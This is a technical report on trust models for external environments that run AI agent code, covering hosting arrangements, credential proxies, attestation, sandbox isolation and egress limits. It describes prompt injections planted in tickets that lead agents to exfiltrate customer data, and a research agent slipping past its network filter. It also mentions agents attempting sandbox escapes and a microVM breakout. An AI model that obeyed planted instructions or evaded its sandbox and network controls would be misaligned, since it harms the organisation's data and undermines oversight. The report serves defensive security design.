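# Trust models for external environments that run AI agent code

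## What an external runner is and who controls each part

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a company's ticket system, so that its output can change things as well as describe them. The model only produces text, so another computer has to carry out what the text requests. The runner is the environment that does this by executing the agent's code and tool calls. The organisation is the party that the agent acts for and whose data and accounts it uses. A runner is external when a different party, the provider, operates it.

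Much of the security thinking about rented computers also applies to external runners, but agents change two things. A model writes the program one command at a time while it runs, so nobody at the organisation has reviewed it beforehand. The agent also needs access to other systems, such as the service where a company stores its code, so the provider often holds keys as well as data. A trust model is a statement of which party the organisation relies on for which property, on what assumption and with what evidence. To write one, an organisation first has to know who operates each part of the runner.

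### One pass through the loop

A company might use an agent on a hosted runner to maintain its code. The agent reads a private repository, installs the packages the code depends on, runs the tests, opens change requests (proposed edits that a colleague reviews before merging) and updates the tickets that describe the work. Suppose a ticket reports a failing test.

The harness, the program that calls the model in a loop, sends the model the ticket, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request, in a fixed format, to run the test suite. The harness applies any approval rules and passes the request to the runner. The runner executes the command inside the sandbox, the restricted space where this one agent's code runs, and returns the output. The harness adds that output, including the error message, to the session's history and calls the model again.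 The next request might be to open a source file, and the one after that to edit it. The loop continues until the model stops requesting tools.

*Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic's engineering post about its hosted agent service, reduces the runner's side of this to a single function, `execute(name, input) → string`, which takes a tool's name and input and returns a string. If the container behind the function dies, the harness reports a tool error to the model, which can try again in a fresh container. According to the post, the harness would work the same way with a phone or a Pokémon emulator behind the function. This is good engineering, but it means that everything the model learns about events on the runner, including whether all tests passed, arrives as a string that the runner supplied.

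Anthropic's first version kept the harness, the session history and the sandbox in one container. If that container failed, the session was lost. Customers who wanted the agent to work inside their private networks had to connect those networks to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves. Model-written code also ran in the same container as credentials, so to get them, an attacker only needed a prompt injection (an instruction planted in material the agent reads) that made the model read its own environment. Separating the parts addressed these problems and allowed different parties to operate different parts.

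The control plane consists of the provider systems that create, schedule and stop sandboxes and hold their settings. Vendors use the term loosely. OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents*, for example, applies it to the harness, so anyone comparing two products has to check what the term covers in each.

### Five hosting arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the provider hosts both the harness and the sandbox. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* describes a fresh Linux container for every session, with packages and network access that the customer configures. OpenAI has offered an equivalent since it launched a hosted harness in September 2026 (*Introducing the Agents API*, 2026). As of late November 2026, Anthropic recommended a "limited" network mode that allows access only to hosts the customer names, whereas OpenAI allowed outbound traffic from the sandbox unless the customer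 or an inherited template restricted it. Both companies also keep the session on their own systems. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* lists conversation history, sandbox state and outputs among the data the company stores, and customers can delete sessions through the API.

A second arrangement leaves the harness with the provider and moves the sandbox to the organisation. In Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, the organisation runs a program called a worker, which collects sessions from a queue at Anthropic, runs each tool call locally and posts the result back. In OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, a similar program called the executor opens an outbound connection and receives commands over it, so the organisation does not have to open its firewall to incoming traffic.

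In this arrangement, the files stay on the company's machines, but tool inputs and outputs still go to the provider because the model needs them to choose its next step. If the example agent opens a source file, the text of that file leaves the company as a tool result. *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* describes a variant in which even the harness process runs on the customer's machines, but prompts and tool results still go to Anthropic for the model to process, and Anthropic stores the transcript. OpenAI warns that a self-hosted sandbox does not make its service eligible for zero data retention, an agreement under which a provider keeps no customer content after processing it. The network rules of a self-hosted sandbox also do not limit Anthropic's web search and web fetch tools, which run on Anthropic's servers, so the customer has to restrict them separately.

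"Self-hosted" can also mean that a third company does the hosting. OpenAI's documentation lists ten sandbox providers for its self-hosted option. Blaxel, one of these providers, explains in its guide *OpenAI Agents API* that OpenAI manages the agent, the model calls and the session state, while Blaxel supplies the computer and the customer's application defines the task. A company that picks this option because of its name has two external providers, though it may have expected none.

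The harness can also belong to a company other than the model's developer. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) announced Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to models. *AWS nasadí modely Claude přímo v datacentrech zákazníků*, in the trade publication Computertrends, reports that AWS runs the agent and stores its memory and session history, the tools and code stay in the customer's account, and Anthropic receives none of the data. The account boundary separates the agent from the tools and code administratively, but AWS operates the hardware under both.

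In the third arrangement, the reverse of the second, the organisation runs the harness and rents the sandbox. For example, a company can build on OpenAI's Agents SDK, a programming library, and follow E2B's guide *OpenAI Agents SDK* to run the commands on E2B's machines. OpenAI's guide recommends keeping the harness apart from the sandbox so that billing, audit logs and human review stay on infrastructure the organisation trusts. Red Hat, which sells a competing platform and reports having studied more than 20 sandboxing products, calls this design a reasonable starting point but advises companies with production systems to move beyond it, because the agent process keeps full access to credentials and only the generated code runs in isolation.

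The two companies are concerned with different failures. A separate sandbox confines the code that the model writes. It offers much less protection if someone manipulates the harness into misusing access that the harness legitimately holds, even if the harness is hosted in-house. Red Hat classifies products by what is inside the sandbox, so it puts provider-hosted and self-hosted sandboxes in the same class. A trust model has to distinguish them because a different party can read the disk in each.

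Fourth, a third party may host only the tool servers. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to models over a network. OpenAI's *Architecture* includes a setting with no sandbox, in which the harness calls remote MCP servers directly. The third party then runs none of the agent's own code, but it executes the agent's requests with whatever authority the organisation has granted. This arrangement is usually combined with another. The example company rents a runner, and if its agent updates tickets through an MCP server that the ticket vendor operates, the vendor belongs in the trust model too. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* distinguishes between MCP servers that the agent contacts from the customer's environment and those that OpenAI's own service contacts. A firewall around the sandbox does not affect the second kind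 of traffic.

In the last arrangement, a partner builds and runs the whole environment, as outside evaluators of AI models do. A model developer gives the evaluator access to a model, and the evaluator writes the tasks, sets up the machines and networks, runs the agent and scores the results. The developer is the organisation here, because the agent runs on its model and through its account. Nearly everything else belongs to the partner. The arrangement has no standard product terms, so the two parties must agree on who may see the transcripts and what the agent may access.

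| Arrangement | Code | Data | Credentials | Network settings | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider hosts harness and sandbox | Provider runs both; organisation chooses packages | Provider stores files and session; organisation can delete them | Organisation grants them; provider's vault holds them | Organisation chooses; provider enforces | Provider keeps session history; organisation can fetch it |
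| Provider hosts harness, organisation hosts sandbox | Provider runs harness; organisation runs sandbox and worker | Files with organisation; tool inputs and outputs also with provider | Organisation for the sandbox; provider for tools it calls itself | Organisation for the sandbox; provider for its own servers | Session history with provider; machine logs with organisation |
| Organisation hosts harness, third party hosts sandbox | Organisation runs harness; third party runs sandbox | Working files with third party; run state with organisation | Organisation, apart from those it passes to the sandbox | Organisation chooses; third party enforces | Agent history with organisation; machine logs with third party |
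| Third party hosts tool servers only | Third party runs the tools | Third party receives the content of each call | Organisation grants access; third party acts on it | Third party for its servers; harness operator for which servers the agent may call | Each side records its own half |
| Partner builds and runs everything | Partner | Partner, including what the agent produces | Organisation issues model access; partner holds the rest | Partner | Partner, which shares them by agreement |

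The table describes typical cases, and a product can move from one row to another. In May 2026 VentureBeat described the split between a hosted agent loop and customer-run execution as setting Anthropic apart from OpenAI, but OpenAI offered the same split four months later. On 12 November Anthropic announced a private beta in *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026). Under the beta, the customer runs the harness and sandboxes and keeps the credentials and session history. This moves the runner back inside the organisation and makes the customer responsible for patching. The model stays outside, as Help Net Security noted in *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026), so prompts still leave the organisation and completions come back.

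### What the example agent can read, change and spend

According to OpenAI's security guide, code that the agent generates can use any files, credentials and network access available in its environment. The example company therefore has to start its inventory with what the environment contains, which is usually more than the task requires.

The agent can read the whole repository, including any password that someone once committed by mistake. It can also read the tickets, including whatever customers wrote in them, and every environment variable in the sandbox. It can read anything on the hosts it can reach, which may include more than the company expects. On Anthropic's hosted runner with limited networking, the company turns on a package manager setting to let the agent install packages. This setting allows access to the package registries and also to github.com, gitlab.com and bitbucket.org,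 where anyone can publish. Anthropic maintains this list of hosts and can change it. Anthropic does not keep versions of environment settings, so a company that wants to know what its agent could reach in the past needs its own record.

The agent can change files in the sandbox, branches in the repository, change requests and tickets. Anthropic's hosted service sets up the repository's access token when it copies the code into the sandbox, so the agent can push edits without handling the token. Other designs use a credential proxy, a service outside the sandbox that adds the secret to approved requests. Either way, the agent cannot leak a credential it never sees, but it can still do everything that credential permits. If the token allows changes to the main branch and the code host has no rule against them, the agent can make those changes even when instructed to "only open change requests".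 Anthropic's service runs shell commands without human approval by default. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, has argued that an agent should at most inherit the permissions of the employee it works for, and he expects many jobs to need less, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026). For example, an agent that fixes tests has no good reason to delete branches or read other teams' code, even if the developer it works for does.

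Spending is easier to overlook. OpenAI charges for the tokens (the units of text a model processes) and tools an agent uses, and it bills hosted sandboxes at its container rates. An agent can also delegate to subagents that work in parallel, up to a limit the customer sets. Closing the stream of progress messages does not cancel the task, so charges can continue after a developer shuts their laptop. Some costs do not appear on the provider's invoice, because a change request may start the company's own automated tests and somebody has to review it.

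### Assuming a property and verifying it

A company assumes a property when it relies on the provider's statement that the property holds, and verifies it when it has evidence that would look different if the property did not hold.

In an example from Anthropic's instructions for self-hosted sandboxes, the customer asks the agent to run `uname -a`, which describes the operating system, and to write the output to a file. The customer then looks for that file on its own machine. If the file is there and describes that machine, the command ran there. This evidence is sound because the customer reads it from a disk it controls, but it covers only one command in one session and doesn't show what the provider stores. The same check provides much weaker evidence on a hosted runner, because the provider's machine produces both the file and the reply.

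The example company can still test some things on a hosted runner. If the company has restricted egress, it can have the agent try to contact a blocked host. Anthropic's sandbox should answer such web requests with an error that names the host. A better test is to have the agent contact a blocked server that the company runs, then check that server's log. A request in the log proves the restriction failed. An empty log is weaker evidence that the restriction works, because the agent may never have sent a request, or may later find a route that it missed during the test.

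For other properties, a company has to rely on documents, which can conflict. In a post about running Anthropic's self-hosted sandboxes on Red Hat's platform, Red Hat promises customers that their execution results stay on their own infrastructure. According to Anthropic's documentation, those results go back to Anthropic. The model cannot continue without them, so Anthropic's account is the one to believe. A company that reads both pages can find the error, but it still has to assume what happens to the results after Anthropic receives them. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, made a related point to Observer about large cloud companies. She said that when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the agent's runtime and the security controls, customers still need some way to test that the controls work.

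Providers also make assumptions about customers. Anthropic's *Security model* is a statement of shared responsibility, which is a provider's published division of security duties between itself and its customer. In it, Anthropic explains that it does not inspect the software image a customer uses for a self-hosted sandbox and could not detect tampering from its side.

Attestation is an attempt to replace some of these assumptions with evidence, in the form of a signed report of a machine's hardware and software that a remote party can check. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent platform built on attestation. It treats the cloud operator as a possible attacker and runs the agents in a confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts so that the operator can't read it. The platform measures each model, tool and agent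 before it can influence the work, and adds the result to an identity that outsiders can check. Users must still trust the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Here it consists of the processor and graphics chip, with their security features, and the platform's own software. The paper assumes that these parts work correctly and that a component behaves as measured once it has passed the check. The system does not try to defend against an attacker who takes over a tool after that point.

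## Two opposite threats: hostile code and a hostile host

A trust model is easier to check when everything the organisation relies on has its own row. Each row lists the property, party, assumption and evidence, along with the asset at stake and the consequence if the assumption is false. The table below has five rows for the case where the example company's provider hosts both the harness and the sandbox.

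| Asset | Property to protect | Party relied on | Assumption | Evidence | Consequence if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | No outsider reads it | Provider | The provider's staff do not copy the files, and no intruder gets into its systems | Contract and audit report | An outsider gets the code, and the company may never find out |
| Repository token | Only the agent's approved requests use it | Provider | The credential proxy keeps the token out of the sandbox and adds it only to approved requests | A search for the token inside the sandbox; the code host's access log | Someone else can push code in the agent's name until the token expires |
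| Main branch | Only changes that a colleague has reviewed get in | Code host | The branch rule also applies to the agent's account | The code host rejects a direct push during a test | Unreviewed code reaches customers |
| Test results | The reported result is the real one | Provider | The runner executes the tests and returns their true output | The company reruns the same tests on its own machine | A reviewer merges a broken change |
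| Customer details in tickets | They leave the sandbox only for approved hosts | Provider | Every route out of the sandbox passes through the egress filter | During a test, the company's own server receives no request from the sandbox | An instruction planted in a ticket can send the details to a stranger |

The evidence column shows that the company is weakest on confidentiality, because it can only assume that its code stays private. If an employee of the provider copied the repository, the contract and the audit report would not change. By contrast, the company could probably detect a false test result from the runner by rerunning the tests.

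In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for weak points in OpenClaw, an agent program that people install on their own computers. At each trust boundary, a point where the program takes in something it does not control, they asked what data an attacker could send across, what privileged operation follows, and which component stands between the two. The same questions help with finding rows. Where tickets reach the example agent, an attacker controls the text, the privileged operation is a command that can read customer details and send them somewhere, and the egress filter stands in between. These answers give the row on customer details.

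The same questions would not have produced the row on source code, because they are about attackers who send something in. The provider doesn't need to send anything, since it already runs the machine that holds the files. The company therefore has to consider attacks by the host on the code as well as attacks by the code on the host.

### When the code attacks the host

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system designed to defend against hostile code. Each job runs in its own micro-VM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly. Ghosh assumes an attacker controls everything inside the micro-VM, including the helper program that Tracekit Box installs there. The system trusts the host machine, the person who approves connections, and a signer, which is a program on the host that decides on requests and signs a record of them.

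This assumption is realistic even if nobody at the company or the provider means harm. A single prompt injection in a ticket or web page can make an agent act against the organisation. An agent can also misuse its access without an attacker. Ghosh cites OpenAI's September 2026 report about a research agent that reached an outside chatbot by a path its network filter did not cover.

Much of the design follows from distrust of the VM. The VM has no network card, so anything that leaves it has to go through a program on the host. Real keys stay on the host, and the agent gets only placeholders. Ghosh decided against putting a monitor inside the VM because hostile code there could kill it or feed it false information.

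The evidence that this works is still limited. The system passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, but these were scripted attacks. Ghosh acknowledges that no study has yet put a capable agent in the VM and instructed it to escape. The checks support the claim that the VM resists those attacks, but they are much weaker evidence that it would resist an agent that searches for new ones.

Ghosh also states that the system trusts the operator and root, the account with full control of the host. That is reasonable on a company's own server, but on a rented machine the operator is the provider. The 13 checks ran on a runner hosted by GitHub, so GitHub was the trusted operator, and nothing in Tracekit Box would have stopped it from reading the VM's memory.

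### When the host attacks the code

Omega, the attestation-based platform that Bodea and colleagues built, is designed for the opposite threat, a hostile host. The adversary controls the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines), the host's operating system, the network, the storage and the scheduler. It can read or change any memory that the hardware does not protect, delay the agent, and replay old messages. Bodea and colleagues describe the confidential VM as "reverse sandboxing" because it protects the code inside from the host, whereas an ordinary sandbox protects the host from the code.

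Omega's assumptions leave out physical attacks, denial of service and side channels, which reveal secrets through traces such as timing. Excluding denial of service is hard to avoid, since whoever owns a machine can switch it off. Excluding physical attacks is a bigger limitation in this setting, because the provider's staff have physical access to the server. The assumptions therefore fit an intruder who has taken over the provider's software, or an administrator who works remotely, but not a provider willing to tamper with its own hardware.

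Suppose an instruction planted in a ticket leads the example agent to run a command that collects customer details and sends them to a stranger. In a confidential VM with no other protection, the processor decrypts memory for this command as it does for any other program in the VM, so the encryption doesn't stop the theft. It also prevents the provider from noticing the theft by looking into the VM. If the stranger's server was not on the list of allowed hosts, Tracekit Box would hold the connection until a person on the host approved it.

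Suppose the agent behaves well but one of the provider's administrators is dishonest. On a rented machine running Tracekit Box, the administrator can copy the repository token from the host's memory, even though the agent never saw it. Ghosh assumes the VM is hostile and moves secrets out of it, while Bodea and colleagues keep sensitive data inside because they assume everything outside is hostile. A company that combined the two designs carelessly could encrypt the VM's memory and leave its most valuable key outside.

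A system can defend against both adversaries, but each needs its own mechanism. Bodea and colleagues say that confidential hardware cannot directly control what an agent does, so they add a separate sandbox for each agent and a policy check on each tool call, both inside the encrypted memory. The check runs where the agent cannot reach it. A credential proxy could run there too, inside the confidential VM but outside the agent's sandbox. This layered protection is not yet fully implemented, since the prototype they tested lacked the hardware privilege levels that separate the layers.

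In the company's table, the rows on the main branch and the customer details mainly concern hostile code, while those on source code and test results mainly concern a hostile host. The token needs protection from both, so moving it out of the agent's reach addresses only the threat from hostile code.

### What the mobile-agent researchers could guarantee

Researchers studied the threat of a hostile host long before language models. In the 1990s, a mobile agent was a program that moved from one computer to another while it was running and took its data along. Like the example company, its owner had to rely on machines that somebody else operated. Wilhelm, Staamann and Buttyán observed in *On the Problem of Trust in Mobile Agent Systems* that many people were working on protecting hosts from agents, while the problem of protecting agents from hosts was largely ignored. In a survey, Claessens,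 Preneel and Vandewalle wrote that untrusted hosts seemed to be the hardest security problem for mobile agents.

*Security for Mobile Agents* (Farmer, Guttman and Swarup, 1996) sorted security goals into those that looked impossible, those that existing techniques could meet, and those that needed new research. One of its examples is an agent that visits two competing airlines to find a customer the best flight. The second airline could raise the fares the agent recorded at the first. Or the first airline, knowing its rival was cheaper, could change the number of seats to book from two to 100. The agent would then fill the rival's plane with bookings nobody wanted, and later customers would have to fly with the first airline.

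The author can easily sign the code so that any honest recipient can detect changes, and hosts can encrypt the agent while it travels between them. But a signature cannot make a host run the code as written. Farmer and colleagues saw no reliable way to find out whether an untrusted host had tampered with its interpreter, the program that executes the agent. Sending test programs does not help much, because a careful dishonest host would misbehave only in rare but important cases. They also saw no way to make the host finish running the agent.

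Farmer and colleagues also thought that an agent could not keep secrets from its host, because the host can read any key the agent needs while it is there. Yee (1997), in *A Sanctuary for Mobile Agents*, agreed that with standard approaches a malicious server sees the agent's complete internal state. Farmer and colleagues therefore expected the airline agent to make only a reservation, with the customer paying separately. Similarly, the example company can let the agent open a change request but keep the authority to merge it elsewhere.

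Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin challenged the claim about secrets in 1998. They pointed out that a host has to execute a program but doesn't have to understand it. Suppose Alice has a function *f* and Bob has an input *x*. Alice encrypts the function as *E(f)* and sends Bob a program that applies *E(f)* to his input. Bob runs it and returns an encrypted result, which only Alice can decrypt to get *f(x)*.

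This works for polynomials because some encryption schemes allow arithmetic on numbers that stay encrypted. If *f(x)* = 3*x* + 5, Alice encrypts the 3 and the 5. Bob, whose input is 4, multiplies the encrypted 3 by 4 to get an encrypted 12, then adds the encrypted 5 to get an encrypted 17. He never sees the 3, the 5 or the 17. This guarantee is strong because it depends on mathematics, not on the host's good conduct. But Alice has to express her program as a polynomial, and Bob can still refuse to run it or run it on a false input.

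*Cryptographic security for mobile code* points out another limit, which matters more for agents. The method works only when the code's originator alone learns the result. If the host is to receive any output, the scheme needs at least a minimally trusted third party. The runner in this report's example constantly needs readable results because it has to install packages, contact other servers and act on what it finds. Later cryptography extended encrypted computation beyond polynomials, with a large loss of speed, but a command that acts on an ordinary server must still reach that server in a form it can read.

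*Time Limited Blackbox Security* (Hohl, 1998) proposes a weaker protection. Scrambling the agent's code and data prevents the host from understanding them or changing them purposefully for a certain amount of time. The agent expires before that time is up, so anything the host learns afterwards is worthless. The scrambled code runs more slowly, and each trip needs a fresh scrambling. The method also protects only secrets that expire, such as a short-lived token, so it would not protect the company's source code.

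It is also hard to say how long the protection lasts. Hashmi and Brooke (2008), in *Towards Time Limited Secure Agent Execution on Malicious Host*, proposed calculating the period from an assumed limit on the attacker's resources. That assumption is awkward to make about a cloud provider with data centres full of computers.

Giovanni Vigna's cryptographic traces are meant to detect cheating by a host afterwards, not to prevent it or provide secrecy. The host logs the agent's steps, including every value that came from outside. It then sends the owner a signed hash of the log, which would no longer match if the host later changed the log. An owner who suspects cheating asks for the full log, reruns the agent with the recorded inputs, and compares the outcome. A mismatch proves that the host did not run the code correctly. The host has to store long logs, and the owner has to repeat the work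 and needs a reason to be suspicious. The method cannot detect a host that ran the code correctly but recorded a false input. *A Framework to Protect Mobile Agents by Using Reference States* (Hohl, 2000) takes a related approach, comparing the agent's state with the state an honest host would have produced.

Traces would be awkward for a language-model agent, because the model's replies would have to count as recorded inputs and even a test suite can behave differently from one run to the next. Checking the finished work is more promising. In code maintenance, finding the cause of a failing test can take a long time, but rerunning the test after a fix is usually quick. This is a partial exception to Farmer and colleagues' argument that an owner normally cannot check a result, because an owner who knew the answer would not have sent the agent.

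Rerunning the tests could miss a back door that a hostile runner added to the change, so a colleague still has to read the change carefully. The rerun can also expose the company to hostile code. In another example from Farmer and colleagues, an agent collects information from an untrusted machine and returns home. The machine has swapped two addresses in the agent's memory, so the agent spies on its own home and reports to the attacker. A hostile runner can similarly turn the company's agent into a source of hostile code, so the company needs its own sandbox for the rerun.

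Farmer and colleagues suggested that an agent's maker supply a function that checks the agent's state before each host starts it, with a signature to protect the function. Tracekit Box applies a similar precaution to an agent's work by refusing changes to files that control automated jobs unless the operator has explicitly allowed them.

Farmer and colleagues also noted an exception to their pessimism in a footnote. An owner with some assurance about the host's hardware and operating system can ensure that the host runs a valid version of a program. Attestation is meant to provide that assurance.

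### When several assumptions have to hold at once

Besides the five assumptions in the table, the company must assume that the provider's harness checks for approval before it passes a command to the runner. This sixth assumption is easy to miss because it concerns how the parts fit together. Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent can be unsafe even when every component is correct, for example when a permission check runs only after the action it should have prevented.

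Suppose that each of the six assumptions is 99% likely to hold. If they are independent, the probability that all of them hold is

0.99⁶ ≈ 0.941,

or 94.1%. The chance that at least one is false is then 5.9%, about one in 17.

The company probably does not know whether the six assumptions are independent. Without knowing how they depend on each other, it can say only that the probability that all six hold is between 94% and 99%. Each assumption has a 1% chance of failing. In the worst case the failures never overlap, so their chances add up to 6%, which gives the lower limit. In the best case all six fail together or not at all, so the chance of any failure is 1%, which gives the upper limit.

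The result depends more on the probability assigned to each assumption than on how the assumptions depend on each other. If each were 90% likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold would be 53% under independence, and the limits would be 40% and 90%. Nobody has measured these probabilities for a hosted runner, so the 99% is only an illustration. Still, the arithmetic shows that assumptions that are individually safe can together leave a noticeable risk.

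Correlated failures give the better result here because every assumption has to hold. The outcome is the same whether one fails or all six do, so the chance of any failure is lower when failures coincide. The effect reverses when one safeguard is supposed to catch the failure of another. Suppose that the provider's egress filter and its alarm for unusual traffic each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail 0.01% of the time, or once in 10,000. If half of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause, such as an intruder in the control plane, both fail about 0.5% of the time, roughly 50 times as often, although neither safeguard has become less reliable on its own.

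Shared suppliers create this kind of dependence. In Omega, AMD's SEV-SNP technology encrypts the VM's memory, provides the privilege levels meant to separate agents from their supervising software, and produces the attestation report on the VM. A serious flaw in SEV-SNP could expose the agent to the host, weaken the barriers inside the VM, and make the report unreliable as a warning of either problem. The graphics chip comes from NVIDIA, so a flaw in that chip might leave the AMD processor's protections intact.

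Tracekit Box has a similar weakness on a smaller scale, because its signer runs on the same host as the program that controls the exits. An attacker who escapes from the VM and gains root access can defeat the containment and forge the record. Ghosh recommends running the signer under its own user account and adding a witness on another host. The separate account would not stop an attacker with root access, but the witness could expose an attempt to rewrite records it had already countersigned.

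The example company relies on its provider in four of the five rows and for the harness. Someone who took over the provider's control plane might be able to read the files, use the token, fake test results and open the egress filter. A second safeguard from the same provider would do little to prevent this. Evidence that another party holds is more useful. For instance, the code host's access log would still show a push made with the stolen token.

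## Isolation and network limits

A sandbox needs both isolation, which restricts what the agent's code can do to the machine it runs on, and network limits, which restrict which other machines it can contact. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026), a post for the hosting company Vercel, explains that code with an open internet connection can follow a planted instruction to upload private files without escaping the sandbox.

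### What the code shares with its host

Programs depend on a kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, use memory and send data over a network. The main kinds of sandbox differ in how directly the agent's code can reach the host's kernel.

In a container, the code has its own view of the files, processes and network, but its requests go straight to the host's kernel. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that a flaw in that kernel could let code escape the container. If a provider runs several customers' containers on one host, they share its kernel, so an escape from one endangers the others.

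gVisor is a user-space kernel, which means that it does much of a kernel's work while running as an ordinary program. It intercepts the code's requests and handles most of them itself. Hostile code first has to find a flaw in gVisor, and even then it has only limited access to the real kernel.

A microVM gives each sandbox its own kernel and uses processor features to separate the sandbox from the host, so a flaw in the guest kernel does not directly expose the host. However, the host still runs the hypervisor and carries the guest's network traffic, and sandboxed code can attack the software that does either. Anthropic therefore cautions that virtual machines are not automatically more secure than gVisor.

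| Type | What the agent's code shares with the host | What an escape usually takes | Kernel version visible from inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | A flaw in that kernel, or a mistake in the container's settings | The host's |
| gVisor | The host's kernel, through a much narrower interface | A flaw in gVisor, and often another in the host's kernel | The one gVisor reports |
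| MicroVM | The hypervisor and the parts of the host's kernel that serve guests | A flaw in one of those parts | The guest's own |

Customers on the same host also share its physical hardware, and they share the provider's control plane whichever type they use.

Stronger isolation can slow code down. According to Anthropic, gVisor adds almost no overhead to pure computation, but it makes simple system calls about twice as slow and can make work that opens and closes many files 10 to 200 times slower. The example company would probably notice the slowdown, because installing packages and running tests involve many small files. Firecracker, Amazon's open-source software for running microVMs, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory.

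A company that chooses a microVM over a container gets a stronger sandbox but loses a way to check whether the provider has patched the host. In a container, the company's agent runs on the host's kernel and can print its version, but in a microVM the same command prints the version of the guest's kernel.

Host patching became important in autumn 2026. Vercel (2026) runs each customer's code in a container inside a microVM, assumes that the code is hostile, and treats only the microVM as a security boundary. In August the company offered researchers up to $1 million in total for breaking that boundary or getting past its network controls. Paulos Yibelo received $50,000, the highest reward for a single report. According to Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* (2026), the reward notice described an escape to the host that could let an attacker read, change and run code in other customers' sandboxes.

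iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* placed the flaw in the host kernel's networking code, although earlier reports had blamed KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. The guest's separate kernel gave no protection because the faulty code handled guests' packets on the host. Yibelo's published demonstration ran Firecracker without its jailer, an extra layer of confinement meant for production use, so it does not show how much an attacker could do on a host with the jailer in place.

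Only a host's operator can fix this flaw, by patching the kernel and restarting the machine. AWS announced on 15 October that its own EC2, Lambda and Fargate services were unaffected and that their customers did not need to act. Vercel still has to patch its hosts, because it rents whole machines from AWS and runs its own microVMs on them.

Yibelo's team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and agents may increasingly find such flaws themselves. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who concluded from trials with GPT-5.6-Cyber that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain an agent with strong hacking skills. The tester blamed the amount of software open to attack, including harmless-looking features such as a display. In *everything hackable will get hacked*, Vercel's chief technology officer reports that Kimi K3, an openly available model with no effective safeguards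 against such work, tried to break out of Vercel Sandbox and failed. One failed attempt is weak evidence that the sandbox is safe, and Yibelo broke out of it soon afterwards.

### Files that outlast a session

Some providers start a fresh sandbox for every session, as Anthropic's hosted service does. Others let customers continue from an old one, which saves the time of reinstalling everything. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) lists being able to restore a used sandbox's state quickly among the benefits of sandboxes. A common way to save that state is a snapshot, which is a copy of the sandbox's disk and sometimes its memory.

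The risk depends on when the customer takes the snapshot. Suppose the example company takes one on Friday, after the agent has worked through a batch of tickets, and starts Monday's session from it. If malicious instructions in a ticket led the agent to alter the program that runs the tests, Monday's session starts with the altered program. The snapshot also carries over any customer details left in temporary files. A snapshot taken before the agent reads its first ticket avoids both problems. It can still contain a malicious package, since packages can run code during installation, and it lacks any security fixes released after that day. The company should therefore rebuild the snapshot regularly from a list of packages it has checked.

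Some changes an agent makes can remain outside its sandbox. Docker's *Security model*, which covers sandboxes on a developer's own computer, describes a store of skills (instructions and scripts) that several agents can use. A sandbox with write access to the store can change what an agent in another sandbox does later, so Docker treats all sandboxes that share the store as part of one trust boundary.

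Docker also warns about agents that edit a developer's working files directly. Such an agent can change files that run automatically during normal work, so its code could later run outside the microVM even if the microVM works perfectly. Some of these files, called Git hooks, do not appear in the usual list of changes.

Docker's *17,600 Actions*, an analysis of the Hugging Face incident, recommends separating read and write permissions wherever changes can outlast the machine that made them. Anthropic suggests a workspace that exists only in memory and disappears when the container stops. For work that has to survive, it suggests an overlay, which keeps the agent's changes in a separate layer until someone has reviewed them.

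### What a customer can test from inside

Pluto Security (2026) tested Anthropic's hosted runner as an ordinary customer in April, during the service's public beta. They allowed the sandbox to contact only api.github.com, then had the agent inspect its environment. They recognised gVisor from the file system's setup. When they removed the settings that send traffic through Anthropic's proxy, direct connections still failed, as did attempts to look up other hosts' addresses. The proxy also rejected the sandbox's token when they tried to reuse it in a second container.

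Any program in the sandbox could read the token, which listed seven permitted hosts, although Pluto Security's researchers had allowed only one. Anthropic had added the other six for purposes such as error reports, and they did not appear in the settings that its API returned. One of them seems to have been an internal package store. Pluto Security reported its findings to Anthropic, which may have changed the service since then.

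A similar test, trying to look up the address of one internet host, would have shown customers of Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter that a mode described as having no network access was not completely isolated. The security company BeyondTrust found that code in this mode could still make such lookups, and that they could carry data in both directions, according to The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026). After receiving BeyondTrust's report in September 2025, Amazon decided that this was intended behaviour and told customers who needed complete isolation to use a different mode, which runs inside a private network that they configure.

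An agent cannot test some properties of its environment from inside, however thorough its tests are. The example company's agent can check which network hosts answer, which files survive from the last session and whether a secret is visible. It cannot check whether the host machine has the latest patches, which other customers share that machine, whether one of them has already broken out of its isolation, or what the provider does with traffic that passes through the proxy. Pluto Security found that Anthropic's proxy decrypted all encrypted traffic to inspect it. This is a standard way to enforce network rules, but it means the provider could read the content.

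### The allowlist as a graph

An allowlist names the hosts that a sandbox may contact and blocks all others. Vercel's default policy instead allows unrestricted internet access. *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (Cloudflare, 2026) describes sandboxes that block all other hosts once the customer lists the allowed ones.

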